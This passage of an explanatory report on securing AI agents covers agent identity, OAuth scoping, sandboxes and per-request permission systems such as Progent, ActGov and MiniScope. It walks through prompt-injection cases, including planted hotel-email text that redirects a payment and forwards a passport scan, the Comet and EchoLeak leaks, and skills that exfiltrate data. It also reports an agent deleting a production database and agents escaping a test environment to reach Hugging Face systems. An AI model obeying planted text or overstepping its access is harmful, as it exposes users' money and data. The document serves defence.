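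Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but applying it now depends heavily on which systems count as sensitive. Meta's web research assistant has [A] and [C] and can fill in forms on any website. Planted text could make it send spam to strangers through their contact forms, which are hardly sensitive systems for the user. Meta lists spam, agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats the rule does not address. In the Hacker News discussion, Ayzenberg described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of injection.

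The categories are also coarse. Saving a draft, opening a web page and transferring €480 all fall under [C], though the user can delete the draft but may never get the money back. Counting properties can therefore be too strict, by requiring supervision when the hotel assistant saves a draft reply after reading the quotes. It can also be too lax, because a coding agent that reads only trusted material may hold every password in the company without breaking the rule. Least privilege would remove the passwords the task does not need, which is why Meta says its rule supplements that principle rather than replacing it.

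Even a company's internal data may fall under [A]. When a Hacker News commenter asked about customer databases, Willison answered that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted. A database that stores customers' emails or web form entries would therefore count, even if staff consider it reliable.

Practitioners object that the agents people want need all three properties. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, says people want an agent to read their data, understand outside information and take action, and that trial projects fail when the agent has too little freedom. Databricks, which sells a data platform, says removing one property is the most effective protection, but considers this impractical for most agents and recommends restricting all three instead.

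Social Gauge, an example agent, reads social media and news, compares them with a retailer's customer records, and writes the results to the company's tables. Databricks gives the agent only the access that the employee using it has, and limits its outgoing connections to approved destinations. Both limits still apply if the model follows a planted instruction.

Databricks also puts detectors in front of the model. In its own test with a few hundred malicious prompts, the detectors cut the attacks' success rate by more than 90%. But the prompts came from an existing collection, so the test gives little evidence of how well the detectors would work against an attacker who adapts. If an attack gets past them, the agent can still misuse anything the employee is allowed to read or change.

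The practitioners' objection shows that the rule is burdensome, but it does not make the full combination safe. The burden depends on the task. Approving one payment is little trouble for a traveller, but an agent that answers a support inbox overnight may be pointless if somebody has to stay awake to approve its replies. Meta concedes that background work of this kind is hard to fit into the rule.

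### How guidance in 2026 uses the rule

Guidance from 2026 mostly treats the combination as a sign of high risk but doesn't ban it everywhere. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that forbidding it may help in higher-risk uses. For an email agent, it suggests reading only trusted senders' messages, limiting access to the inbox, or allowing replies only to approved recipients. It tells organisations to weigh such limits against the loss of usefulness.

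Podala Narasimha proposes a stricter default for agents that manage servers, under which a session should not combine all three properties without human approval. In his design, each property has its own control outside the model: tool permissions limit what the agent reads, access rules protect sensitive systems, and network rules limit where it can send data. He reports no measurements of how well the design works.

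Authors from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, included the combination in a chapter of a 2026 cloud security guide. AWS's *Agentic security*, a summary of the chapter, says that preventing any single component from having all three capabilities substantially reduces the risk. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, the authors put even more emphasis on refusing every tool call that no rule explicitly allows. They also want a person to check high-impact actions, however confident the system is.

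Applying the limit to each component instead of the whole session gives weaker protection unless the designer also restricts what passes between components. Suppose one component reads web pages and sends a summary to another, which can search customer records and send email. Neither component has all three capabilities, but an attacker can plant instructions in a web page that reach the second component through the summary and make it email the records to the attacker.

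## What credentials and surroundings should an agent be given?

How much that attacker gets depends on whose login the second component uses. A salesperson's login limits its searches to that person's customers, while an account with access to the whole database exposes everyone in it. An organisation has to choose the login before any request arrives, and also decide what the agent's machine can reach.

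### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest option is to give the agent its user's login, as Comet did. The services it visits then can't tell the agent from the user. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common but says it leaves nobody clearly accountable. When someone disputes a payment, the records name only the user, even if the agent made it.

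Another arrangement is a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. If one account serves all staff, it needs access to everything any of them might ask for. An employee who isn't allowed to open a colleague's mailbox can then ask the agent to open it, and the mail system checks only the agent's account, which has access. The agent becomes a confused deputy even though the employee planted no text. In its advice on agent identity, Microsoft also warns against sharing one secret among several agents, because nobody can then tell which agent acted and withdrawing access is slow.

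NIST and Microsoft both recommend giving the agent an identity of its own. When it works for somebody, its requests carry that person's identity as well. NIST wants the agent's permissions to be "bound to and by the identity of the user". Suppose a company offers the hotel assistant to its staff, and a manager asks it to book a room:

| Action | Manager may do it | Assistant may do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
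| Read the manager's mailbox | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay €480 from the manager's travel card | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay €1,500 from the manager's travel card | Yes | No, its limit is €1,000 | Refused |
| Open the team's salary records | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read another manager's mailbox | No | Yes, when working for that manager | Refused |

The service performs an operation only if the user's permissions and the agent's permissions both allow it. The assistant could have opened the salary records if it had used the manager's own login, or read the other manager's mail if it had used a shared service account.

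This works only if every service makes both checks. Microsoft advises that each tool should recheck the agent's role and permissions on every call instead of trusting the software that coordinates the agent, which amounts to complete mediation. Many systems are not built for this. Frontier Model Forum points out that the main login standards assume predictable software and a single identity, either a person's or a machine's. The problem is harder for consumer websites, because a shop may be unable to tell an agent using its user's password from the user. Some products offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's logins. This mode would have been enough to summarise Brave's Reddit thread.

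An agent that carries both identities can still do anything both identities are allowed to do. A payment of €480 to the account in hotel C's hidden text would pass both checks, so stopping it requires a narrower credential.

### How OAuth narrows a credential

Many agents still connect to services with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password for software. API keys often give broad access and stay valid until somebody cancels them, and anyone who obtains one can use it. The coding agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, used a key that gave it far more access than its task required.

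OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The app sends the user to the service's own login page, which lists the access the app is requesting. If the user agrees, the service's authorisation server issues an access token, which the app presents with each request. The app never sees the password. The token carries one or more OAuth scopes, which are short labels for permissions, such as "read mail". The service defines these scopes, and they are often broad, so "read mail" usually covers all the user's mail, including sensitive attachments such as a passport scan.

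Tokens can be short-lived, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the app exchanges for new access tokens so the user doesn't have to approve access every hour. A thief then has more to gain from stealing the refresh token. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the app, so a copied token is useless without the key. These measures don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own valid token, which may take only seconds.

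Microsoft also suggests time limits for permissions. Under its advice, an agent keeps a stable identity and has minimal permissions by default, gets more for a specific piece of work, and automatically loses the extra permissions afterwards. This addresses cases where a team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broad access that nobody revisits.

Token exchange lets software trade one token for another at an authorisation server. The new token can be for another service, carry fewer permissions, and identify both the user and the agent acting for them. The hotel assistant could exchange a general token for one that works only at the payment service, whose records would then show that the assistant paid on the manager's behalf.

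Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, replace the short label with a structured description of what the agent wants to do. NIST says that concern over coarse scopes prompted it. A request to make one payment from one card might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "card_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "identifier": "manager-travel-card",
  "amount": "480.00 EUR",
  "payee": "Hotel B"
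}
```

The type, actions and identifier are standard fields, while the payment service would define the amount and payee. If the authorisation server issues a token limited to these exact values, the service can refuse a payment of €540 to hotel A or €480 to an unknown account. It would also refuse the €510 that hotel B charges after adding city tax, so the agent would have to request a new token.

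Somebody still has to fill in the request correctly, and a model that has read hotel C's email may enter the wrong payee. The payment service also has to support requests this detailed. If it offers only a "payments" scope, the agent's access to the card isn't limited to the one payment the user wanted. Task-specific policies provide a way to write such narrow permissions for each new request.

### Handing work to another agent

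When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, it should pass on fewer permissions than it holds. If the first agent holds the set of permissions P and the second may hold at most Q, the second should receive only the permissions in P ∩ Q that its task requires. For example, if the hotel assistant has a second agent look up hotel reviews, that agent should get web search but not the assistant's mailbox or card, and its access should end when the lookup does.

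Token exchange can produce a narrower token, but only if the authorisation server's rules restrict the new one. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing details of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that each step can narrow that authorisation.

A receiving agent may lack the authority to finish its task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, observes that neither the Model Context Protocol nor Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, specifies what should happen in that case. The safe course is for the agent to ask whoever can grant the missing permission, and to stop if nobody grants it.

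AGNTCY illustrates the gap with a 2026 OpenAI security evaluation in which agents that were supposed to solve a benchmark escaped their closed environment through a previously unknown flaw. While looking for anything that would help, they then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example only partly supports AGNTCY's point, because a procedure for requesting access helps only if the agent uses it. It is stronger evidence for removing other routes to the goal. NIST similarly warns that an agent with tightly limited permissions may find and use forgotten credentials.

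### Credential proxies

A hijacked agent could send even a narrow token to someone else. A credential proxy keeps the token out of the agent's reach. The agent sends its request without the token, and the proxy adds it, forwards the request to the service and returns the result. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends supplying secrets without sharing them with the agent.

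This prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. If the proxy adds the card's credential to any payment request it receives, the assistant can still pay the attacker's account without ever seeing the card number. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy then uses its authority for whoever asks. To avoid this, it has to check which agent sent the request, for which user, and whether that particular payment is allowed.

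A proxy can also let one application use permission the user gave to another. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers connect many agent applications to one outside service, using a single fixed ID with that service. Once a user has approved that ID, an attacker with a different application may be able to gain access without the user's further consent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires such a server to get the user's consent separately for each application that registers with it.

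The same rules require a server to reject any token issued for a different server and forbid it from passing on a token it has received. To call an outside service, it must obtain a separate token. A token stolen from a calendar server is then useless at a payment server, provided the payment server checks which server the token was issued for.

### Where the standards stand

NIST is still gathering views on agent identity. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to show how organisations can apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to agents. NIST asked the public, among other things, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf. The project would initially cover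 agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) had released a summary of them and was still taking comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), lists a draft project description as a future step. NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide based on a working example, but until it does, organisations that deploy agents have to choose among the existing standards themselves.

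MCP already has authorisation rules based on OAuth, and its maintainers released a new version on 28 July 2026. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, concludes that the new version's six authorisation changes clarify established practice without adding fundamentally new concepts. For example, when a response includes the name of the authorisation server that sent it, an application must now check that name. This makes it harder for a malicious server to obtain a credential that an honest one issued. A separate extension, now stable, lets an employer decide centrally which MCP servers its staff can use.

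One of the clarifications is in tension with least privilege. When an agent needs an extra permission partway through a task, its application should request the new OAuth scope along with all the scopes it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs, but permissions then accumulate over a long task unless something else removes them. Microsoft, by contrast, advises returning to minimal permissions after each piece of work.

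MCP's authorisation still assumes that a person is at a browser to give consent. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, acknowledges this and says that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The maintainers plan to use token exchange, among other standards, to support agents that have their own identity or act for an absent user. They also want an agent's helpers to receive narrower authority than the agent itself. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, but the roadmap is not a firm commitment. Frontier Model Forum adds that the security of MCP's access controls depends on how carefully people implement them as well as on the protocol.

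### What a sandbox prevents and what it breaks

A coding agent needs further limits because it runs commands on a machine, often with all of the user's permissions on that machine. A sandbox can limit which files and networks those commands reach. NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory, based on their experience with the most serious attacks that planted instructions enable.

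They want the operating system to enforce these controls. Software that checks the agent's tool calls can detect a request to run a script, but not what the script does once it starts. An attacker can also use a permitted program to launch a forbidden one. The operating system handles every file write and network connection, whichever program makes it, so it can apply the limits even to a program the agent has just written.

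**Network destinations.** The agent may connect only to approved addresses. This stops an agent that follows planted instructions from sending source code or passwords to an attacker's server, or from opening a connection through which the attacker can control the machine. NVIDIA also recommends restricting the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, because they can carry data out too. The agent must ask before it downloads a software package or reads documentation from an unapproved site, and frequent questions lead to approval fatigue. A longer list of approved addresses reduces the number of questions but gives an attacker more places to send data. In EchoLeak, the data left through a service that Microsoft had approved.

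An agent's workspace is the project folder where it is supposed to work. Other folders contain files that the computer runs automatically, for example whenever the user opens a command window. An agent that changes one of these files can plant code that runs later, outside the sandbox. But blocking all writes outside the workspace interferes with ordinary work, such as installing a tool for use in every project or correcting a file in a neighbouring one. NVIDIA would let the user approve some of these writes, but an organisation should block writes to known sensitive locations even if the user approves them.

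NVIDIA says an agent should never change configuration files, even with the user's approval. These files determine which commands the agent may run, which tools it starts and what instructions it follows. Some are inside the workspace, so the rule about other folders does not protect them. They can also contain commands that run outside the sandbox, and if a project shares them, one poisoned file can affect everyone who copies the project. Under NVIDIA's rule, the user has to edit the file by hand to update the agent's instructions or add a tool.

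NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, blocking the agent from reading files outside the workspace. An agent with only the mandatory controls might still read the user's private keys, and the network limit would have to stop it from sending them out. Of the three abilities in Willison's trifecta, the mandatory controls mainly restrict external communication, so a mistake in the list of approved addresses could expose everything the agent can read.

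A sandbox also can't distinguish between different uses of an approved connection. A payment to hotel B and a payment to an attacker may go to the same payment service, and at the operating system level both are encrypted traffic to an approved address. The payment service, or a proxy that can read the request, has to check the payee.

### Why a written instruction is not a boundary

Developers often state limits in a file that the agent reads. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this file is called CLAUDE.md, and a developer might write in it that the agent must never publish a package or log customers' details. The model reads these instructions as text and decides how to act. Claude Code also has permission rules and sandbox settings, which block an action whatever the model decides.

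*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many security rules in public CLAUDE.md files have a built-in control that could enforce them. The study used 481 files found through GitHub's code search in August 2026. A program picked out 4,661 lines or sentences with words such as "never", "must" or "ask before". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and judged that 144 of these (16.6%) had a matching control.

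Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers or each other's. A control counted only if it covered the whole rule, including any condition or approval. Based on their agreed labels, an estimated 4.4% of security rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The estimate was 14.3% under a looser standard, where a control only had to be able to target the command, file or site in question.

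The model was a poor judge of which rules had a matching control. It found every match that the practitioners accepted, but only 35% of the matches it claimed were correct. At that rate, about 50 of its 144 matches were right. It also missed about a third of the security rules in the passages it classified. The two practitioners were more consistent. They agreed on whether there was a matching control for 111 of the 115 passages that both considered security rules.

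The model usually erred by focusing on a command that a permission rule could block and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Claude Code can block a particular command outright, but it can't enforce a rule to publish a package only when making a release, because a permission rule can't detect whether a release is under way. It also can't enforce "never commit secrets", because no built-in control scans the content for them. Developers can't easily tell from the wording which rules are enforceable, and Claude Code doesn't mark them.

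Agents may still follow the rules outside the 4.4%, and teams may enforce them with their own checks, which Yan did not examine. The strict standard also excludes partial protection, such as a control that asks before every publication, which could still prevent a serious mistake. The sample came from one product and mostly from new, little-known projects. In a separate check, the program's word list caught only 66.3% of the security rules in a file.

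Written instructions still affect what agents do. Yan cites earlier research in which removing one sentence about the agent's scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But if breaking a rule could expose customers' data or delete a database, a control outside the model also needs to enforce that rule.

### Who is responsible for which control

No single company controls the model, the login system, the sandbox and the website the agent visits. Frontier Model Forum's brief divides the work among five groups:

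| Group | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate likely uses, assess risks and improve defences against injection and poisoned memory |
| Deployers, who offer the agent to users | Provide sandboxes, least-privilege access, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs |
| Tool and harness providers | Supply the tools and the software around the model that others build into their agents |
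| Third parties, such as shops and websites | May be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has |
| Users | Choose what to use the agent for, and grant or withdraw its permissions |

Deployers therefore have most of the responsibility for agent identities, tokens and sandboxes. The brief is much less specific about tool providers, although some checks are possible only in their software. For example, an MCP server has to reject tokens meant for other servers, and a deployer can't make up for a server that accepts them. Yan also suggests that providers of coding agents show beside each written rule whether a control enforces it.

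The division is hardest to apply when someone installs a coding agent on their own computer. That person is both deployer and user, and may have written "never touch the production database" in a file without knowing that a separate setting limits what the agent can do. Unless they look for that setting, their agent will have only the limits the provider turned on by default.

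## How can permissions be fitted to a single request?

A general limit, such as the hotel assistant's €1,000 cap on payments, has to allow anything the user might reasonably ask for, but a policy for one request can be much tighter. The basic method is to derive the policy from the user's words before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written, then have ordinary code check every tool call against it. Planted text can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the policy because the policy is already fixed.

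Many agents lack this kind of check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common software for building agents, by default, treats giving the model a tool as authorising its use. An agent with a payment tool can then make any payment the tool accepts.

### A policy for the hotel booking

The user asked the assistant to "book the cheapest of the three hotel quotes in my inbox, under €600". A model that sees only this sentence and a list of the available tools might write this policy:

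| Tool | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Search mailbox | Searches for hotel quotes |
| Read message | Up to three messages from those search results |
| Pay by card | One payment of at most €600 |
| Send or forward message | Nothing |
| Any other tool | Nothing |

Hotel C's hidden text contained instructions to forward the user's passport scan and to pay a different account. The policy blocks the first instruction because the assistant can't forward anything. The assistant also can't open the message that contains the scan, unless that message is among the quotes.

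The policy allows the second instruction because a payment of €480 to the attacker's account is still one payment under €600. The user never named a payee, so no policy based on the request alone can specify the right one. The policy can only limit the loss to €600.

The policy also blocks some legitimate actions when nobody is attacking. If hotel B asks for a reply to confirm the booking, the assistant can't send one.

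*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a designer has to apply least privilege: the tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the arguments of each call (such as a recipient or an amount), the data that a tool returns, and the permissions that a helper agent receives. The hotel policy mostly restricts tools and arguments. The mail tool could also restrict returned data by giving the assistant each hotel's name and price instead of the whole message.

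### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

Progent puts such policies into practice. As Shi, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Progent*, each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and may set conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, or match a text pattern. In simplified notation, the payment rule might be:

```
allow pay_by_card when amount <= 600 and currency == "EUR"
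```

For each call, Progent checks the tool's forbidding rules first, then its allowing rules, and blocks the call if none match. By default, it returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can continue the task another way. The conditions apply to the arguments of a single call, so the rule above doesn't limit the assistant to one payment. To enforce that limit, Progent would have to withdraw the rule after the first payment.

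In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o to run the agent and to write the policies. They let the agent use harmless read-only tools for every task. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many of its user's tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated agent tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

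Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy. When the researchers kept that policy fixed for the whole task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. Rules about tool arguments also mattered. A simpler defence that chose the tools for each task but ignored their arguments stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it had to either block a tool or allow every use of it.

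These results come from attacks prepared in advance, and Narisetty and colleagues' test of an adaptive attack was too small to show how well Progent would work against a determined attacker. Progent also helps less when the agent's model already resists most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it.

Some attacks, such as hotel C's false price, don't break any rule. Shi and colleagues exclude these and attacks that only change the text of the agent's answer.

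### When a task reveals new needs

Permissions are harder to fit when a request does not reveal what the agent will have to do. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent then needs permission to read more mail and to post on Slack.

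Suppose a user wants an agent to do the tasks listed in one email, but another email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent receives both emails as text from a mail tool. Refusing every new permission would stop the agent from finishing the user's tasks, but if the software grants every permission the emails call for, the agent will also be able to forward the inbox to the stranger.

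Progent requires approval for policy changes that add any permissions and applies other changes automatically. After a tool call, a model first decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need an update. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't.

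In the example, permission to read recent mail and post on Slack needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, Progent can automatically restrict posts to that account. A rule that lets the agent forward the inbox would need new approval, even if the planted text had misled the model that drafted the rule.

This guarantees that nobody can add a permission unnoticed, but the remaining permissions may still be the wrong ones. Suppose the hotel policy allows one payment to any payee, and hotel C's text persuades the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account. Because this change narrows the policy, it would take effect automatically. The attacker would gain no new power, but the assistant could no longer pay hotel B.

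How well Progent works also depends on who approves additions to the policy. Its 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo was measured with the software accepting every addition, to imitate a careless user. Rejecting every addition stopped slightly more attacks. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make, but any of those updates could come from an attacker.

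*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver makes such a change visible but can't determine whether the user would want it. The criticism therefore still applies if the software approves every change.

A designer can instead limit an agent's permissions at the start of a task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts what a task will need before any repository text or tool output is available, so comments planted in the code can't influence the prediction. CapScope uses the prediction to set a limit for the whole task, and helper agents get their permissions from within that limit. But if the prediction omits something the task needs, the limit will block legitimate work unless someone can raise it.

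### ActGov's fixed rules for changing tasks

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, also fix the limits in advance, but they let the agent change its plan and judge each call by its context. ActGov applies three kinds of rules:

- **Task permissions** give the agent the minimum tools and resources for the user's original request.
- **Hard invariants** apply to every task. One of them blocks outgoing network actions that stem from injected content.
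- **Procedural obligations** set conditions for doubtful cases, such as when it is unclear where an argument came from.

The hotel assistant could therefore have permission to pay but still need the user's approval if the account number came from an email. Its permissions wouldn't have to grow after it read the quotes.

Before anyone uses the agent, a model drafts the general rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds. A solver then searches for any case that the rules allow but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the result, and the rules then stay fixed.

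While the agent is working, code applies the rules to a short record of each proposed call. Some fields come directly from the software, such as whether the task permits the tool or a required approval is outstanding. A model fills in others, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The model must pick from a fixed list of answers, so planted text can't make it write a new rule. But it could still pick the wrong answer, and the code would then apply the rules to an inaccurate record.

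The researchers compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results for agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
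| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov, with rules developed on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov, with rules developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

Progent did well on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it prevented most of the legitimate work. This supports the worry that policies based on the request work less well when a task's steps are hard to predict. However, a competing system's developers made the comparison, and they may not have set Progent up as its own developers would.

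ActGov kept much more of the agent's usefulness on AgentDyn, but only with rules developed for that benchmark. With rules from the other benchmark, the agent completed 10% of its tasks. The researchers split pairs of tasks and attacks between development and testing, so the same user task could appear in both. The 60% figure may therefore be too optimistic for tasks that ActGov's developers have never seen.

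The rules also took human effort. GPT-5.5 drafted them over ten rounds, and people reviewed its work. The agent completed 53.3% of its tasks when DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the AgentDyn rules in five rounds without human review, and about 30% when two other models wrote them. ActGov looks more suitable for a company whose agent does similar work every day than for a general assistant.

### MiniScope's smallest set of permissions

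*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) finds the smallest set of services' existing OAuth scopes that covers a task. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, ranking a scope as more sensitive if it permits more tools.

The agent submits a plan that lists the tools it wants to use. MiniScope then solves an integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Here, each unknown records whether to grant a scope. In a simplified version, let xₛ be 1 if the software grants scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let wₛ be the number of tools that s permits. The problem is then:

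```
minimise     the sum of wₛ · xₛ over all scopes s
subject to   for every tool t in the plan,
             the sum of xₛ over the scopes that permit t is at least 1
             every xₛ is 0 or 1
```

The objective keeps the grant small, and the first constraint ensures that the agent can use every tool in its plan. Suppose a mail service offers "read" with four tools, "send" with two, and "full access" with twelve. For a plan to read and send mail, the solver picks "read" and "send" over "full access" because together they grant only six tools. For a plan that only reads the hotel quotes, it picks "read" alone.

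MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have, with choices similar to those on a phone. It checks each call against the approved scopes and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

The plan comes from the agent, which MiniScope doesn't trust. If hotel C's text leads the assistant to add "forward message" to its plan, the solver will find the smallest set of scopes that allows forwarding. The user then has to notice that booking a hotel shouldn't require forwarding a message. Zhu and colleagues define security as every executed call having a permission the user granted, which is weaker than requiring every call to serve the request. MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a granted scope.

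Progent, by Shi and colleagues, assumes that an attacker has no influence over the user's request. MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, is more cautious. It assumes that the user means well but that the request may include planted instructions, because people paste in emails and web pages.

MiniScope's tests used made-up requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the permissions instead of MiniScope's solver, commercial models found the best set, by MiniScope's own definition, in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. The solver also identified six real connectors that had more access than they needed. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. None of these figures measures how often an attack would succeed.

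Some tasks also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, and found this was true of 3.2% of Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft's office services. In these cases, the competing sets always authorised different operations, so somebody had to decide which extra powers were less dangerous.

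Choosing the scope that permits the fewest tools does not necessarily minimize risk, because a scope that only deletes files may permit fewer tools than one that reads calendars. Official sensitivity ratings can also be crude. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that allows 11 operations and one that allows 355.

### Limiting a browser agent to relevant websites

Rules about tools work poorly for clicks and keystrokes, so Google's design for Chrome instead restricts which websites a browser agent can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls this Agent Origin Sets, where an origin is roughly a website.

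The design gives each task two sets of origins. The agent can read pages in the read-only set, and it can also click and type on pages in the read-writable set. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including ads and other embedded content from unrelated sites.

The model that plans the agent's steps can propose a new site, but a separate gating function decides whether that site is relevant to the task. The gating function never sees the content of web pages, so a page can influence it only through what the planner proposes. A variant of Chrome's alignment critic, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, makes the decision for new sites. The same check applies when a page would send the agent to a new site.

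In the Comet attack, a user wanted a summary of a Reddit thread. Under Chrome's full design, Reddit could be read-only for that task. If the planted comment led the planner to propose Gmail, the gating function, which would not have been exposed to the comment, would have to determine whether summarizing a Reddit thread requires access to Gmail. Even if it wrongly allowed Gmail, the agent couldn't post the login code on Reddit, because Reddit would be read-only.

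To prevent leaks through web addresses, Chrome's design limits addresses written by the model to known, public ones. The check is done by ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. An address with the user's passport number added would presumably fail the check, even if the site were well known.

Origin sets don't distinguish between actions on the same site. If the user asks the agent to reply to the Reddit thread, Reddit has to be writable, and planted text could change the reply. A writable mailbox could likewise let the agent email anyone, unless another control stops it.

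Google had built only part of the design when it described it on 8 December 2025. The first version tracked the read-writable set but didn't yet have a separate read-only one. Parker said Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tuning them. He gave no figures for how many attacks the design stops, though Google offered up to $20,000 to researchers who showed a breach of its security boundaries.

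### Skills that do more than the user asked

Excess permissions can also come from software the user has installed. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent uses for a type of task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that records periods of focused work and draws a chart of them. When a user asks for the chart, the skill's instructions also direct the agent to collect details of the computer and its command history and send them out, and to send the report to somebody on Telegram.

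Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report to Telegram is fine if the user asked for that, but not if they only wanted to see a chart. Wu and colleagues therefore define an action as over-privileged if it is sensitive and the request either doesn't authorise it or doesn't need it. In symbols, for action a and request p:

```
OverPriv(a, p) = Sensitive(a) and (not Authorised(a, p) or Unnecessary(a, p))
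```

SkillScope applies this definition in four steps:

1. It maps the skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of connected actions, and a model marks any action that may not fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It generates requests that should trigger each marked action.
3. It runs each request twice in a sandbox, once with the action and once without it. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded when the action was missing.
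4. It rewrites the skill so that the agent performs the action only for requests that call for it.

SkillScope therefore prepares limits for the kinds of requests a skill might receive, before a user makes one. In a test on 200 skills that people had labelled, it found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 others. It then flagged 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. People who checked a sample of these agreed with about 94% of the verdicts. Written instructions were involved in 5,541 of the flagged skills, and scripts in 1,498. An over-privileged skill isn't necessarily malicious, because a careless author can also ask for more data than a task needs.

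The rewriting reduced the number of cases in which a request triggered an over-privileged action from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks in the test. When the researchers deleted the suspect actions instead, the agent completed only 144, because some requests needed actions that were excessive for others. The test seems to have used the same requests that shaped the new limits, so SkillScope may perform worse on other requests.

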